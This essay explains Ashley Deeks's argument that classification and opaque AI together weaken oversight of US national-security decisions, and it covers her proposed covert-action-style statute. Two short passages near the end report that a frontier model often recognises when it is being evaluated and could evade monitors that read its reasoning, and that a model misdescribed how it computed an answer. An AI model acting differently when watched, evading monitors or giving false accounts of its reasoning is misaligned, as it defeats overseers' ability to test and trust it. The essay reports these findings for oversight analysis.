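# Ashley Deeks's "double black box" argument: secrecy, opaque AI and democratic accountability in national security

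## Government secrecy, opaque algorithms and the values oversight protects

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, uses the term "double black box" for US national-security decisions that classification hides from outsiders and that officials make with AI systems whose workings even insiders cannot fully explain. In her book *The Double Black Box* (2025), she argues that secrecy had already weakened the checks on the executive branch and that opaque AI weakens them further. She treats the use of AI in national security as inevitable and asks who can keep it lawful and competent.

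Deeks has first-hand experience of the secret side of government. According to the Berkman Klein Center's profile *Ashley Deeks*, she spent nearly a decade in the State Department's legal office, including a post as embassy lawyer in Baghdad while Iraq negotiated its constitution. In 2021 and 2022 she was a White House associate counsel and deputy legal adviser to the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president. She is now vice dean of the University of Virginia's law school.

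The book combines two lines of Deeks's research. In *Secrecy Surrogates* (2020), she asked who can check classified activity when the public cannot see it. She also studied how armies and intelligence agencies might use AI, such as to predict an attack before a war starts. In a webinar for University of Virginia School of Law alumni, held while she was still writing the book, Deeks said that citizens already struggle to judge what their government does in secret. She asked what happens when the people making those secret decisions adopt tools that they may not be able to interpret either. Three chapters of the book describe this problem, and three discuss responses: traditional checks, nontraditional checks, and international regulation.

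### The national-security box

Classification is the legal system that restricts government information to people who hold a security clearance and need the information for their work. It therefore also limits what people inside the government can see, some more than others. As Deeks explains in Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja's podcast *The Double Black Box* (2025), a Justice Department lawyer with clearance for a case about nuclear secrets will not learn about a counterterrorism operation on the other side of the world. Only a few officials can see nearly anything they ask for. Alan Rozenshtein, a former government lawyer who interviewed Deeks, recalled having no idea what was happening two feet in front of him.

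Much of this secrecy has a good reason. Governments rely on sensitive intelligence and technology that they cannot describe to their own citizens without also revealing them to adversaries. Deeks says she does not want to abolish classification, but she objects to its abuse. In *Secrecy Surrogates* she identifies four kinds of abuse: officials can hide a bad or self-serving policy, hide incompetent work, hide a violation of the law, or avoid having to defend a decision in public. The executive order on classification forbids officials to classify information in order to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, or to prevent embarrassment. Deeks reads the ban as a sign that officials had classified information for these reasons.

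Secrecy can also cause mistakes, even when officials act in good faith. An official who must defend a plan to skeptical outsiders will usually find some of its flaws beforehand. When only a handful of people know about the plan, fewer of them can ask awkward questions. In *The Double Black Box*, a Just Security essay that preceded the book, Deeks lists sloppiness and groupthink (the tendency of a closed circle to talk itself into agreement) among the habits that secrecy encourages. She argues that security officials have the same cognitive biases as everyone else and work in conditions that can worsen those biases.

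Her example is the Gulf of Tonkin incident. In August 1964 the Johnson administration told Congress that North Vietnam had attacked two American destroyers. The reported attack had not happened, but Congress gave President Johnson an open-ended authorization to use force in Vietnam. In *Losing public law values*, the Miller Center's excerpt from the book, Deeks argues that Congress would probably have refused such broad terms if more policymakers and members had known the truth. Her claim can't be tested, but the case shows why she cares about how many people know a secret, as well as whether the public eventually learns it.

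Deeks borrows the legal scholar David Pozen's distinction between deep and shallow secrets. A secret is deep if a small group of similarly placed officials conceals its existence, so that nobody else can ask about it. It becomes shallower as more people, and more kinds of people, learn of it, even if the information itself stays classified. Deeks wants secrets to be shallow wherever possible. She uses the term "secrecy surrogates" for actors who can see some classified information and check it on the public's behalf.

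### The algorithmic box

In older software, a programmer writes the rules. If the program rejects a loan application, an auditor can find the line of code that caused the rejection. Deeks uses lung scans to explain how machine learning, the method behind most current AI, works differently.

Programmers show a system 1,000 labeled images, 500 from patients with lung cancer and 500 from patients without it. The system uses many adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn each image into a guess. Training compares each guess with the right answer and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the parameters reflect whatever features separate the two sets of images, though no human chose those features and a radiologist may be unable to say what they are. The programmers then test the system on 200 images it has not processed before. According to Deeks, such systems now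 do better than doctors, even where nobody knows how they reach their conclusions.

Reading the parameters does not help much. As Rozenshtein put it to Deeks, no single artificial neuron activates to mean that a figure in drone footage is a terrorist, because the relevant information is spread across the whole network. Researchers in explainable AI are still trying to recover the reasons for a system's outputs. Deeks welcomes the work but has two doubts about it. Her understanding, which she offers as someone who is not a computer scientist, is that systems become less effective as they become more explainable. This is better read as an assumption than as a finding. She also points out that a system can produce an explanation that makes sense to a human but has nothing to do with how it arrived at the output. Deeks says that most of her concerns would remain even if the inner box became somewhat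 clearer, so her argument does not depend on the assumption about effectiveness.

Rozenshtein objected that people are black boxes too, because they invent reasons after the fact, often without knowing it. Deeks agreed, but answered that Congress can call the treasury secretary to testify and keep asking questions until it gets something close to the truth. That is harder to do with a neural network. Deeks's distinction seems right, because overseers have long practice in testing human explanations, unreliable as they are.

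In the lung example, the test on 200 fresh images measures how often the system is right but does not explain its results. A good error rate might be enough for many purposes. But a hospital can check a doubtful scan against a biopsy, whereas an agency that acts on a prediction about who is dangerous may never find out whether the prediction was correct. Test scores are a weaker substitute for explanations when feedback is that poor.

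Deeks had narrow AI in mind, meaning systems built for one fairly specific task, and assumed that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at every cognitive task) was not imminent. Rozenshtein put the odds of it arriving within a few years at about even. Deeks replied that general systems would magnify the problem she described, because Congress would understand them even less and the agencies that control them would gain even more power.

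### Three reasons a system can be opaque

People call a system opaque for different reasons. Jenna Burrell drew the standard distinction between them in *How the machine thinks* (2016), an article on everyday systems such as spam filters and credit scoring.

A system may be opaque because someone keeps it secret. In national security this is often the government, but it can also be a contractor that will not disclose its training data. Deeks notes that the Freedom of Information Act, which lets citizens request government records, does not apply to contractors. A system may also be opaque to users who never learned how such systems work. The staff of the National Security Commission on AI, an expert group that Congress created, interviewed officials at different levels of seniority who, according to the staff's words quoted in the Miller Center excerpt, "freely admit they do not understand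 basic AI concepts." Finally, a system may be so complex that even an expert with full access cannot say why it produced a given output, and only this is algorithmic opacity in the strict sense.

Distinguishing secrecy, ignorance and complexity matters because they have different remedies. Disclosure, or a clearance for the right person, can address secrecy, and training can address ignorance. Neither does much about complexity, which requires better science or a decision not to use the system. In Deeks's metaphor, secrecy is the outer box and complexity is the inner one, but much of her evidence concerns officials and legislators who lack technical training. This problem is serious, but money and time could fix much of it, so an argument that AI has made oversight harder in principle has to rest on complexity.

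### What oversight is supposed to protect

Deeks judges government by what she and other lawyers call public law values. She settles on four.

Legality means that officials obey the Constitution, statutes and international law. Deeks asks readers to imagine that the military and the CIA had used AI tools to find Osama bin Laden, and that the lawyers who reviewed the raid also had to consider this. Competence means that operations are well planned and executed, and that officials do not waste public money or keep using a tool that fails. Accountability means that someone can trace an error to a person, office or agency and make them answer for it. Secrecy already makes this difficult, because after a drone strike that kills civilians, outsiders often cannot tell whether the Defense Department or the CIA carried it out. If an AI system was involved, the people who developed and trained it might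 also be responsible.

The remaining value is justification, the duty to give reasons. Deeks discussed it at length in *Secret Reason-Giving* (2020), where she argues that giving reasons in public can improve decisions, deter abuses of authority and keep officials closer to legal standards. She then examines what happens to these benefits when the reasons are classified. When officials rely on an opaque AI system, there may be nobody who knows the reasons for a decision.

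Deeks chose these values because they concern how a government makes decisions. Americans disagree about whether their government should use AI tools to interfere in foreign elections, or build facial recognition to use against a group overseas that some call terrorists and others call freedom fighters. She thinks that people of any party can agree that the government should act lawfully and efficiently, and that officials should answer for their choices. But a surveillance program could be legal, well run and carefully justified to the right committee, and still be something that most citizens would reject if they heard of it. Deeks's four values give an overseer few grounds to object to such a program.

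Deeks divides the actors who might defend these values into two groups. The traditional checks are Congress, the courts (among them the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which reviews surveillance applications in secret), executive branch lawyers, inspectors general and whistleblowers. The nontraditional checks are technology companies, foreign allies, and states and localities.

### AI already in use

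In her Just Security essay, Deeks writes that the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and two intelligence agencies, the CIA and the National Security Agency, have started using AI. The Defense Department uses computer vision, software that recognizes objects and activity in images, to search thousands of hours of drone footage for threatening behavior and ultimately for potential targets. AI also increasingly drives cyber operations, and Deeks worries that American and foreign cyber tools could clash and escalate so quickly that they start an armed conflict no human decided to start.

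The Pentagon's use of AI has grown since Deeks wrote. More than 100,000 personnel now use the Maven Smart System, its main AI platform for data analysis and targeting (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's AI chief says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than humans can verify it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

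Outsiders have trouble answering questions about competence, such as whether the tools work well. Advocates say AI makes targeting more accurate and reduces harm. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence for either claim. A rise in deaths after the military adopted a tool does not prove the tool caused it, since the wars and the rules of engagement may have changed too. An investigator trying to separate these causes would need strike records, which are largely classified, and some account of what the system contributed to each strike.

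### What is new in the argument

Scholars have written about government secrecy for decades, and Deeks says she did not invent the phrase "AI black box." In a review, *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (2025), Faiza Patel, who co-directs the national security program at the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, points out that others had already observed that secrecy and opaque AI together create serious problems for oversight. Patel credits Deeks with using her close knowledge of how the executive branch works to show in detail how the combination impedes accountability in practice.

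Government secrecy and opaque AI each weaken the usual remedy for the other. When a bank or a social network uses an opaque system, outside researchers can sometimes probe it, compare how it treats different people and publish what they find. Classification prevents most of this scrutiny. The usual remedy for secrecy is to give a few trusted people access, but access helps less when the officials they question cannot explain the system's output either.

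## How secrecy and opacity together weaken each check

Deeks's argument about oversight has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Classification leaves the oversight of national-security decisions to a small number of insiders.
2. Those insiders check a decision largely by asking for the reasons behind it and judging whether the reasons are good.
3. When a decision rests on the output of an opaque AI system, nobody can fully give those reasons.
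4. So AI further weakens oversight that secrecy had already weakened.

The first premise is close to a description of how classification works. The other two need more support.

### Why insiders depend on reasons

Deeks told the University of Virginia School of Law that she had set out to write about how AI could make secret decisions even less transparent. Colleagues at a faculty lunch asked how often officials have to give reasons for classified decisions. She decided to answer that question in *Secret Reason-Giving* before returning to AI.

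Deeks found that officials often give reasons in secret to courts and Congress, to superiors and subordinates, to other agencies and to allies. An official who has to justify a decision must slow down, consider more information and pay attention to legal limits. Giving reasons also constrains later decisions. If the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the top US military officer, releases a high-profile detainee and explains why, officials at the State Department or the CIA who know the explanation will expect the same result in the next similar case, and will probably object if they don't get it. They would have much less basis for objecting if the first release had not been explained.

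Secret reasons can also fail badly. After the September 11 attacks, Justice Department lawyers wrote memos approving harsh interrogation techniques, and other officials relied on them for several years. Deeks therefore claims only that secret reasons are better than none, which is all her argument about AI requires.

Officials can sometimes justify a decision that relied on AI without knowing how the AI produced its output, so the premise that nobody can give reasons once AI is involved is too strong. Suppose software flags a truck in drone footage, and an analyst sees a rocket launcher in the footage. The analyst can justify the next step without knowing why the software flagged the truck, because the software only supplied a tip. Opacity matters most when officials can't confirm the output some other way, for example because it is a prediction, it draws on more data than anyone could read,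 or there is no time to check. Deeks's argument is strong for those uses but much weaker where officials can confirm the output themselves.

### Whether the combination does extra harm

Deeks writes in her Just Security essay that AI will "compound" existing oversight problems. That could mean only that overseers now have two problems, secrecy and opacity. Her premises support the stronger conclusion that the two together do more harm than the sum of their separate effects, though this is an inference and not her own wording.

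Because secrecy and opacity each block the usual remedy for the other, anyone checking such a system needs both a clearance for that program and the skill to evaluate a neural network. Few people have either, and far fewer have both. In the Miller Center excerpt, Deeks notes that even fewer officials than usual can judge an AI system's quality, which she thinks could lead to groupthink. Opacity in effect makes a shallow secret deeper, because although several offices may know that a program exists, most of them can't ask a useful question about it.

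The size of this extra harm depends on staffing. An agency could remove most of it by giving a few dozen independent testers security clearances and full access to the system. The agency would still face the kind of opacity that banks and hospitals face.

### Agency lawyers and engineers

Lawyers inside the executive branch matter more in national security than elsewhere, because so few disputes reach a court. Deeks expects them to have trouble tracing the data behind an AI system, especially if a contractor trained it. The government may have collected some of that data without a required warrant or despite a promise not to, and a lawyer who doesn't know what is in the data can't tell whether it did. The lawyer also can't easily learn which factors the system weighs. Some treaties and statutes also seem to assume that a human will make a particular judgment, which leaves it unclear whether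 the government may use AI for that judgment.

The government has already misinformed a court about technology it did not understand. In 2013 the director of national intelligence declassified documents showing that the National Security Agency had failed to comply with court orders on its bulk collection of telephone records. *Will Cyber Autonomy Undercut Democratic Accountability?* (Deeks, 2020) quotes the official explanation that the technology was complex and that parts of the agency lacked "a shared understanding" of how it worked, which led to "unintentional misrepresentations" to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC). Deeks expects such errors to become common with neural networks.

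The case is good evidence that officials misdescribe complicated systems, but it does not involve algorithmic opacity in the strict sense. According to the explanation, the errors came from gaps in understanding between parts of the agency, which better communication could have closed. With an opaque model, there might be no one who knows the right answer.

Deeks also expects power to move from lawyers to engineers, who often have no legal training but build values into a system when they decide which outcomes it should prioritize. In Rozenshtein and colleagues' podcast, she said that lawyers should be involved before anyone builds a system. She doubts this happens now, partly because agencies buy many tools from private companies, and worries that lawyers will have to fix problems after the purchase.

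Her article on cyber operations describes a possible shift in the other direction. Military lawyers now advise commanders during a conflict without consulting other agencies. If engineers have to write legal limits into a system beforehand, lawyers from the State Department or the National Security Council may have time to insist on being consulted. Which shift occurs will depend on who is involved early in the system's design.

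### Congress

Deeks pointed out in a lecture that Congress relies on the executive branch for much of its information (Handrinos, *Accountability Within the Double Black Box*, 2026). AI makes it harder for legislators to know what to ask for. According to Patel, they may not know why an AI-powered weapon failed, how much autonomy it had, or whether that autonomy contributed to civilian harm. They may also not know that an important intelligence report relied on AI. So they may not know which incidents deserve an investigation.

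Congress has had similar trouble without AI. It struggled for months to see the classified policy on how officials approve offensive cyber operations, an ordinary document that members could read once they had it.

Even a well-informed Congress may not want to intervene. *Frictionless Government and Foreign Relations* (Deeks and Eichensehr, 2024) uses "frictionless government" to mean situations in which both parties, both houses of Congress and the president overwhelmingly agree on a policy. The opposition party then has little reason to criticize, Congress stops contesting the president's choices, and agencies argue less with one another. The paper's historical examples include the internment of Japanese Americans, the Vietnam War, and renditions and torture after September 11, all of which were supported by statutes that passed by wide bipartisan margins.

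These cases show that consensus can be dangerous, but not how often it leads to disaster. Deeks and Eichensehr say that the response to Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine was frictionless but had not produced the same problems when they wrote. They see elements of the pattern in policy toward China. On the podcast, Rozenshtein suggested that Congress would not slow down an AI race with China even if a system occasionally led the military to bomb the wrong village. Deeks replied that he might well be right. Explainable AI wouldn't solve this serious oversight problem, because better explanations are of little use to a Congress that doesn't want to ask questions.

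### Courts, leaks and rival agencies

Courts can act only when someone brings a case. Few national-security cases reach them, and judges usually defer to the executive branch in those that do. Deeks adds that judges' unfamiliarity with technology will make them even less likely to hold anyone responsible. AI probably weakens this check only a little, because most courts were doing so little to begin with. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) is an exception, since it reviews surveillance applications regularly and already works within the secrecy that Deeks calls the outer box.

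Deeks also writes that AI seems, "at least at first blush," to weaken leaks and disputes between agencies as checks. *Secret Reason-Giving* suggests how this might happen, since it argues that officials dissatisfied with an explanation may leak it, and that a poorly reasoned decision is more likely to leak than a careful one. Officials can often recognize bad reasoning in a memo, but a model's risk score gives them no reasoning to fault, and a leaked file of parameters would mean little to a reporter. Other leaks would still be damaging, such as a report that an agency uses a system in secret or has hidden the system's error rate.

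Opaque AI may also make it harder for agencies to check one another. A diplomat can more easily challenge the CIA's interpretation of an informant's story than a model's analysis of a million intercepted messages. Deeks also expects the Defense Department and the CIA to gain power over the Treasury, State and Justice departments, because they will adopt high-risk AI faster. Rozenshtein was not convinced, since the Treasury and State also do a lot of analysis that AI could help with. Deeks called her view a hypothesis and said she had no direct evidence for it.

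### Double unaccountability

Deeks calls it "double unaccountability" when secrecy hides who acted and AI makes it unclear who was at fault. An investigator who knows which agency carried out a strike must still decide whether to blame the people who supplied the data, trained the model, approved its purchase or acted on its output.

Contractors add more people to this chain and make it harder to see. The public usually doesn't know what is in their contracts, and various treaties don't bind these companies. Deeks thinks many company officials are less attuned to the laws of war than the military is. She also cites reports that some contractors on Project Maven, the Pentagon program that uses AI to analyze drone footage, persuade the Pentagon to buy unremarkable technology by describing it in military language. In such cases, even the Pentagon may not know how poor the product is.

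Part of this problem has a legal solution. Deeks mentions that Volvo accepts responsibility in advance for accidents that its self-driving cars cause. A government could likewise make the agency that uses a system answerable for its errors, whatever caused them. Applying that rule would not require understanding the model, but secrecy would remain an obstacle because someone would still need to know which agency had used the system.

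### A cyber tool that strikes back

Deeks's main case study is a cyber conflict that begins before any official has decided on one. Militaries have a strong incentive to automate cyber defense because attacks can move faster than people can react. A 2016 report by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, described a tool that inspected three million packets of data per second on one unclassified network. The National Security Agency reportedly developed, or tried to develop, a system that could launch counterattacks by itself. When Deeks wrote in 2020, fully autonomous offensive systems were still speculative.

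Suppose the United States deploys a tool that can block an attack and then disable the computers it came from. Before deployment, its engineers know how they built it and how it performed in tests. Military commanders know the rules for using it. Congress may not know that the tool exists, because spending laws do not necessarily describe weapons in detail. Even if Congress does know, its members may not understand the risks. The engineers can't be sure how the tool will interact with a rival country's secret system either, because they can't test it against that system.

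Then an attack arrives through hijacked servers in an uninvolved country. The tool identifies the servers and strikes back. No official has decided on this strike, and perhaps none knows about it. American officials have said that whether a cyber operation counts as a use of force depends partly on who carried it out and what they intended. Deeks thought it virtually impossible for an autonomous system to judge intent. Congress has authorized responses to sustained cyber campaigns by Russia, China, North Korea and Iran, but the government can rely on that authority only if it knows that one of them is responsible.

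The country that owns the servers now sees an unprovoked American attack. If it also has an automated tool, the two systems may react to each other in ways neither side planned, much as trading algorithms have caused sudden stock market crashes. Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, warned that a machine's counterattack could accidentally bring down an airplane.

American operators may soon notice that something has gone wrong without knowing why. The law requires the Pentagon to tell the congressional defense committees about certain sensitive cyber operations within 48 hours, but a great deal could happen in that time. The rule covers operations that officials have determined carry a medium or high probability of retaliation, detection or collateral effects, so it might not apply promptly if they had rated the tool as low-risk.

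Afterward, investigators would have to reconstruct the exchange and explain it to legislators. Deeks compares this with the much easier task of identifying the source of mines found on oil tankers. Reporters would have no battlefield to visit. Logs could record what each system did and when, but perhaps not why the American tool treated the servers as a target.

Some scholars think fears of cyber escalation are exaggerated. Deeks cites Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan, who point out that little has occurred so far, perhaps because states often lack a suitable cyberweapon when they want to retaliate. Leaders may also hesitate to respond. Deeks answers that autonomous tools might find targets faster, behave less predictably and make it harder for states to signal their intentions. A tool that responds on its own also removes the leader's chance to hesitate. But she thinks it is far from clear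 that states would deploy such tools without keeping meaningful control, and Work wanted automated safeties and human oversight.

The example is persuasive in showing how Congress could lose its role, but speed causes much of that loss. A fully explainable tool could also start a conflict before anyone told the president. Opacity matters more before and after the tool acts, when engineers try to predict what it will do and investigators try to learn why it did it.

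### Could AI be easier to check than people?

Rozenshtein replied that human minds are black boxes too, and he went further, arguing that a government lawyer might prefer an AI system to a human targeter. The lawyer can train the targeter but has no idea what goes on in his head, while engineers can train an AI system more directly and keep improving it. Rozenshtein compared this with self-driving cars, where too much caution can lead to deaths because the alternative is human drivers.

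The US government argues against a new treaty on autonomous weapons partly on the grounds that machines are not affected by fatigue or by seeing a friend die, and might eventually kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. Deeks has called this argument reasonable. It challenges her view because a system could be more lawful on average even if nobody can explain its individual decisions. Of her four values, legality and competence might improve while justification gets worse.

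Agencies can also log everything a system does and run it through the same scenario thousands of times, which they can't do with a human commander. Deeks conceded that transparent algorithms might be easier to audit than human decision-makers. Repeated tests of an opaque system can still reveal an error rate, or show that a small change in the input changes the result. These tests are less useful if the scenarios don't resemble real operations or nobody knows the right answers.

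Testing also relies on a system behaving the same way in the field. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra often recognizes when it is being evaluated. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator with early access to the model, concluded that this made its tests less informative. This is a problem for general-purpose models, but there is little reason to expect it in a program that only classifies images of trucks.

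Another proposal is to write the law into the software, but this requires programmers to interpret the law. Deeks described an experiment in which Lisa Shay and colleagues asked 52 programmers to write code to detect speeding in real driving data. One group was told to follow the letter of the law, another its intent, and the third a detailed specification. Their programs issued very different numbers of tickets to the same drivers. The programmers had to decide whether three seconds of speeding counted, whether two offenses a few miles apart were one violation or two, and whether the weather mattered.

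The laws of war require commanders to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, which takes far more judgment than applying a clear rule such as a speed limit. Deeks concluded that it will be very hard to build an autonomous weapon that people can trust to comply with these laws, though she did not rule it out. She suggested that limiting a system to areas without civilians might help.

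The experiment shows that someone has to make these choices, which is a good reason to involve lawyers early. It doesn't show that code is worse than human discretion, because police officers also disagree about whom to ticket, and their disagreements are harder to see. Written rules would at least let a lawyer with a security clearance read the choices and object to them. That benefit mostly disappears if engineers instead train a neural network on examples of lawful strikes, because the network contains no written rule to read.

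### How opaque AI still is

Researchers can now explain some of what happens inside a large model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced the internal steps by which one of Anthropic's models produced particular answers. Their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts. When they asked the model how it had added two numbers, it described the method children learn in school, but it had used different internal steps. This is direct evidence for Deeks's warning that a system's explanation may sound sensible and still be wrong.

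Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers can read it. OpenAI reports in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra that the model could evade monitors that read this reasoning. The finding comes largely from tests in which evaluators told the model to evade the monitors, and OpenAI also found it less likely than an earlier model to violate security and safety restrictions. Still, OpenAI writes in the system card that the results underscore the need for ways to audit a model beyond reading its reasoning.

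Deeks's premise that AI is opaque still holds for the most capable general-purpose models. Anthropic and OpenAI can inspect every part of their own models but cannot fully explain them. An inspector general examining a contractor's product would usually have less access and less expertise than the developer.

Overseers may be able to measure a problem that nobody can explain. If an agency's staff suspect that a model does worse on one kind of task, they could give it matched tasks, change only the description of the work, and compare the results. A clear gap would support their suspicion without revealing the cause. This method would also work on a classified system if someone with a clearance thought to run the comparison and the agency allowed it.

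## What Deeks asks of Congress, the courts and the executive branch

Deeks wants more people with security clearances to question high-risk AI systems, both before and after agencies start using them. Most of her proposals are procedural rules about who must approve a system, who must be told about it, and when. They mostly leave open what the government may do with the system.

Her reason is partly political, as it was for her choice of public law values. She thinks people agree more easily on procedure than on substance, a point she repeated in the March 2026 lecture that Handrinos reported. There is also a practical reason, which is that a rule about who has to sign can still apply after the technology changes. The Institute for Law & AI points out that Congress can't easily anticipate all the choices involved in building and deploying a government AI system, let alone write rules for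 each of them.

Deeks makes an exception for nuclear command and control, where she would ban AI. She also suggests that Congress bar high-risk uses likely to influence American politics or public opinion. An agency then could not release a deepfake (a realistic fake video or recording) aimed at foreigners if it was also likely to sway Americans.

### A statute modeled on covert action

Deeks's main proposal is a framework statute, a law that sets the procedure for a class of executive decisions without deciding each case. She models it on the law governing covert action, in which the United States seeks to influence events abroad while hiding its role. Congress developed that law over years, responding first to the Church Committee, a 1970s Senate inquiry that exposed intelligence abuses, and later to the Iran-Contra affair, in which Reagan administration officials secretly sold arms to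 Iran and used the proceeds to fund Nicaraguan rebels.

Under this law, the president must sign a written finding before an agency acts. In an emergency the president can decide first, but must put the finding in writing within 48 hours. A finding can't approve an operation retroactively. The president generally informs the intelligence committees beforehand, but in extraordinary circumstances may tell only eight congressional leaders. Congress doesn't vote on the operation, though members who object can argue with the president in private or try to cut off funding.

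Deeks (2023), in *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?*, adapted each of these steps to AI:

| | Covert action law | Deeks's AI statute |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Operations abroad in which the US hides its role | Tools that pose a significant risk of death, or whose exposure could foreseeably do serious damage to US military or diplomatic relations |
| Who approves | The president, in a written finding | The president, in an "AI Determination" that describes the tool and names the agencies that may use it |
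| What the president must conclude | The operation is necessary to support an identifiable foreign policy objective and is important to national security | The tool is necessary to promote national security, and its benefits outweigh its risks |
| Legal limit | No violation of the Constitution or a statute | No violation of the Constitution or US law |
| Notice to Congress | Generally before the operation starts | Within a short time after the president signs |
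| Later duties | Keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" | Keep the relevant committees informed, including about significant failures and significant changes in use |

Under the AI version, an agency could start using a tool before any legislator had heard of it, which the covert action law allows only as an exception. If Congress thought presidential approval too slow or burdensome, Deeks would accept having Cabinet-level officials sign for their own agencies' tools. According to Brookings' *Regulating the use of artificial intelligence (AI) on the battlefield*, she has also described an option in which the president is only told that a high-risk tool is in use.

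A president's signature makes one person answerable for the decision to use a neural network, which helps with the problem of double unaccountability, although it does not make the network easier to understand. The review before the signature may matter more. Several administrations have had a group of lawyers from different agencies review draft covert action findings, and Deeks expects an AI statute to produce a similar process. Officials who would otherwise never have heard of the tool would get a chance to object.

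### A targeting tool under the statute

Suppose the Army wants software that searches drone footage and intercepted phone signals for buildings where fighters store rockets. The software ranks the buildings, and an officer approves each strike.

The lawyers would first have to decide whether the statute applies. Deeks's examples of the riskiest tools include those that start a conflict or use force autonomously, and those that lead directly to decisions to detain or prosecute people. The Army's software does none of this, because an officer makes the final decision. Her general test, a significant risk of loss of life, would cover it. If Congress wrote only the examples into law, it would miss much of the targeting software that the military already uses. Even the most familiar category is hard to define. Tan (2026) observes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an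 Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

If the statute applies, the Army drafts an AI Determination and lawyers from other agencies review it. A State Department lawyer might ask whether an ally supplied the phone data and on what conditions, and a Justice Department lawyer might ask whether any of it came from Americans. Someone also has to assure the president that the benefits outweigh the risks, which requires measuring how often the software picks the wrong building. Officials can ask for that error rate without understanding how the network works. The president then signs the determination, and the committees that oversee the Army receive notice.

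Months later, a strike hits a clinic that the software had ranked highly. The Army reports a significant failure. Committee members ask why the software ranked the clinic so highly, and the Army may not know.

Rozenshtein said on his and his colleagues' podcast that sign-offs and hearings open the outer box but not the inner one. Deeks conceded that they probably can't open the inner box directly. She thinks they could still help, because officials who expect Congress to ask for a system's explanation have a reason to make sure it produces one. Congress could also cut off funding until the system reached a set level of accuracy.

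Cutting off funding seems like a better tool than demanding explanations, because Congress can base the decision on measured errors. An agency under pressure to satisfy a committee might settle for an explanation that sounds sensible but is false.

The example also exposes a gap in the draft. Deeks would require the president to report significant changes in a tool's use, but the contractor could retrain the software on new footage without changing how it is used. The old error rate might then no longer hold, so Congress would need to require new tests, and perhaps a new determination, after any major retraining.

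### Systems that never stop running

Patel raises the broader difficulty that laws on covert action and war powers are written for a limited number of identifiable events, such as an operation or a troop deployment. But a battlefield command system may run around the clock and produce a constant stream of results.

Deeks's statute avoids part of this difficulty because the president would approve a tool and not each of its outputs, and an agency's decision to start using a tool is an identifiable event. The difficulty returns when the agency has to keep Congress informed. According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief said in a sworn court filing that a government version of the chatbot Grok had contributed to work in the Maven system during the Iran war. That work helped the military deploy more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000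 targets within 96 hours. No committee could review so many decisions in four days. It is also not obvious what would count as "the tool" on a platform as broad as Maven.

Patel concludes that Congress will have to set criteria for which AI-assisted decisions or incidents must be reported to it. It could, for example, ask for a report whenever a system's error rate passes a set level or a strike that relied on AI kills civilians. To comply, the agency would have to record which strikes relied on AI, which would be useful in itself.

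Patel also doubts that legislators and their staffs could evaluate what they received, whether training data, an inventory of systems or a simulation of how one works. Deeks's proposed Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence is a partial answer. Her Just Security essay describes a committee that would serve as Congress's in-house think tank, with a permanent staff and a subcommittee on national security. The staff could learn the technology and retain that knowledge from one Congress to the next. For this to help, the committees that control military and intelligence budgets would still have to take the staff's advice.

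If Congress can't agree on a framework statute, Deeks wants it at least to require regular reports, like the existing ones on offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence surveillance. She also draws on the War Powers Resolution of 1973, which requires a president who sends forces into hostilities without authorization to notify Congress within 48 hours and withdraw them within 60 or 90 days unless Congress approves. Deeks would require similar notice of certain AI decisions. In the cyber example, such notice might at least let Congress debate what to do next. Patel agrees that reports would improve on the status quo.

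The Institute for Law & AI would go further than Deeks. It proposes that Congress designate certain high-risk areas in which the executive branch could not deploy AI without Congress's prior approval. This would give Congress a vote, which the covert action law does not. But a divided Congress could also block a safe and useful system by failing to take it up.

### What judges could demand

Deeks doesn't expect much from the courts. The most promising one is the FISC, the secret surveillance court. To monitor a particular person under Title I of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the government must show probable cause that the person is a foreign power or its agent. If part of the evidence came from an AI system, Deeks expects the judges to ask about the system's training data, parameters and error rate. She thinks a judge can ask such questions without much technical knowledge.

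Patel is not sure that the court would ask for these disclosures, and suggests that Congress require them in the application. The error rate would probably help a judge most and the parameters least.

Patel would also have the court examine the use of AI under Section 702 of the act, which let the government monitor nearly 300,000 foreigners overseas in 2024 without individual court orders. The court could do this when it periodically reviews the rules for this surveillance. This might matter more than scrutinizing individual applications, since a flawed system could affect far more people, including the Americans who communicate with the targets.

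Deeks hopes that judges in ordinary courts will change what developers build, an argument she set out in *The Judicial Demand for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019). For example, the Social Security Administration might act on an algorithm's recommendation that its witness can't explain to the judge. If the judge rules that this isn't good enough, the agency has a reason to buy a system whose recommendations can be explained, and developers have a reason to make one. Judges would work out case by case what counts as an adequate explanation, which may differ between a criminal trial and a dispute over benefits.

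Few of these cases would involve classified systems, but Deeks hopes that public rulings will influence secret programs indirectly. A decision about facial recognition under the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, might lead government lawyers to reconsider a similar secret practice at their agency. The lawyers would have to apply the ruling themselves, because people rarely sue over programs they don't know about.

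### What the executive branch could do without Congress

Deeks wants the executive branch to create an interagency process for reviewing high-risk AI, whether or not Congress acts. Presidents Obama and Biden set up similar processes for targeted killings and, reportedly, for offensive cyber operations.

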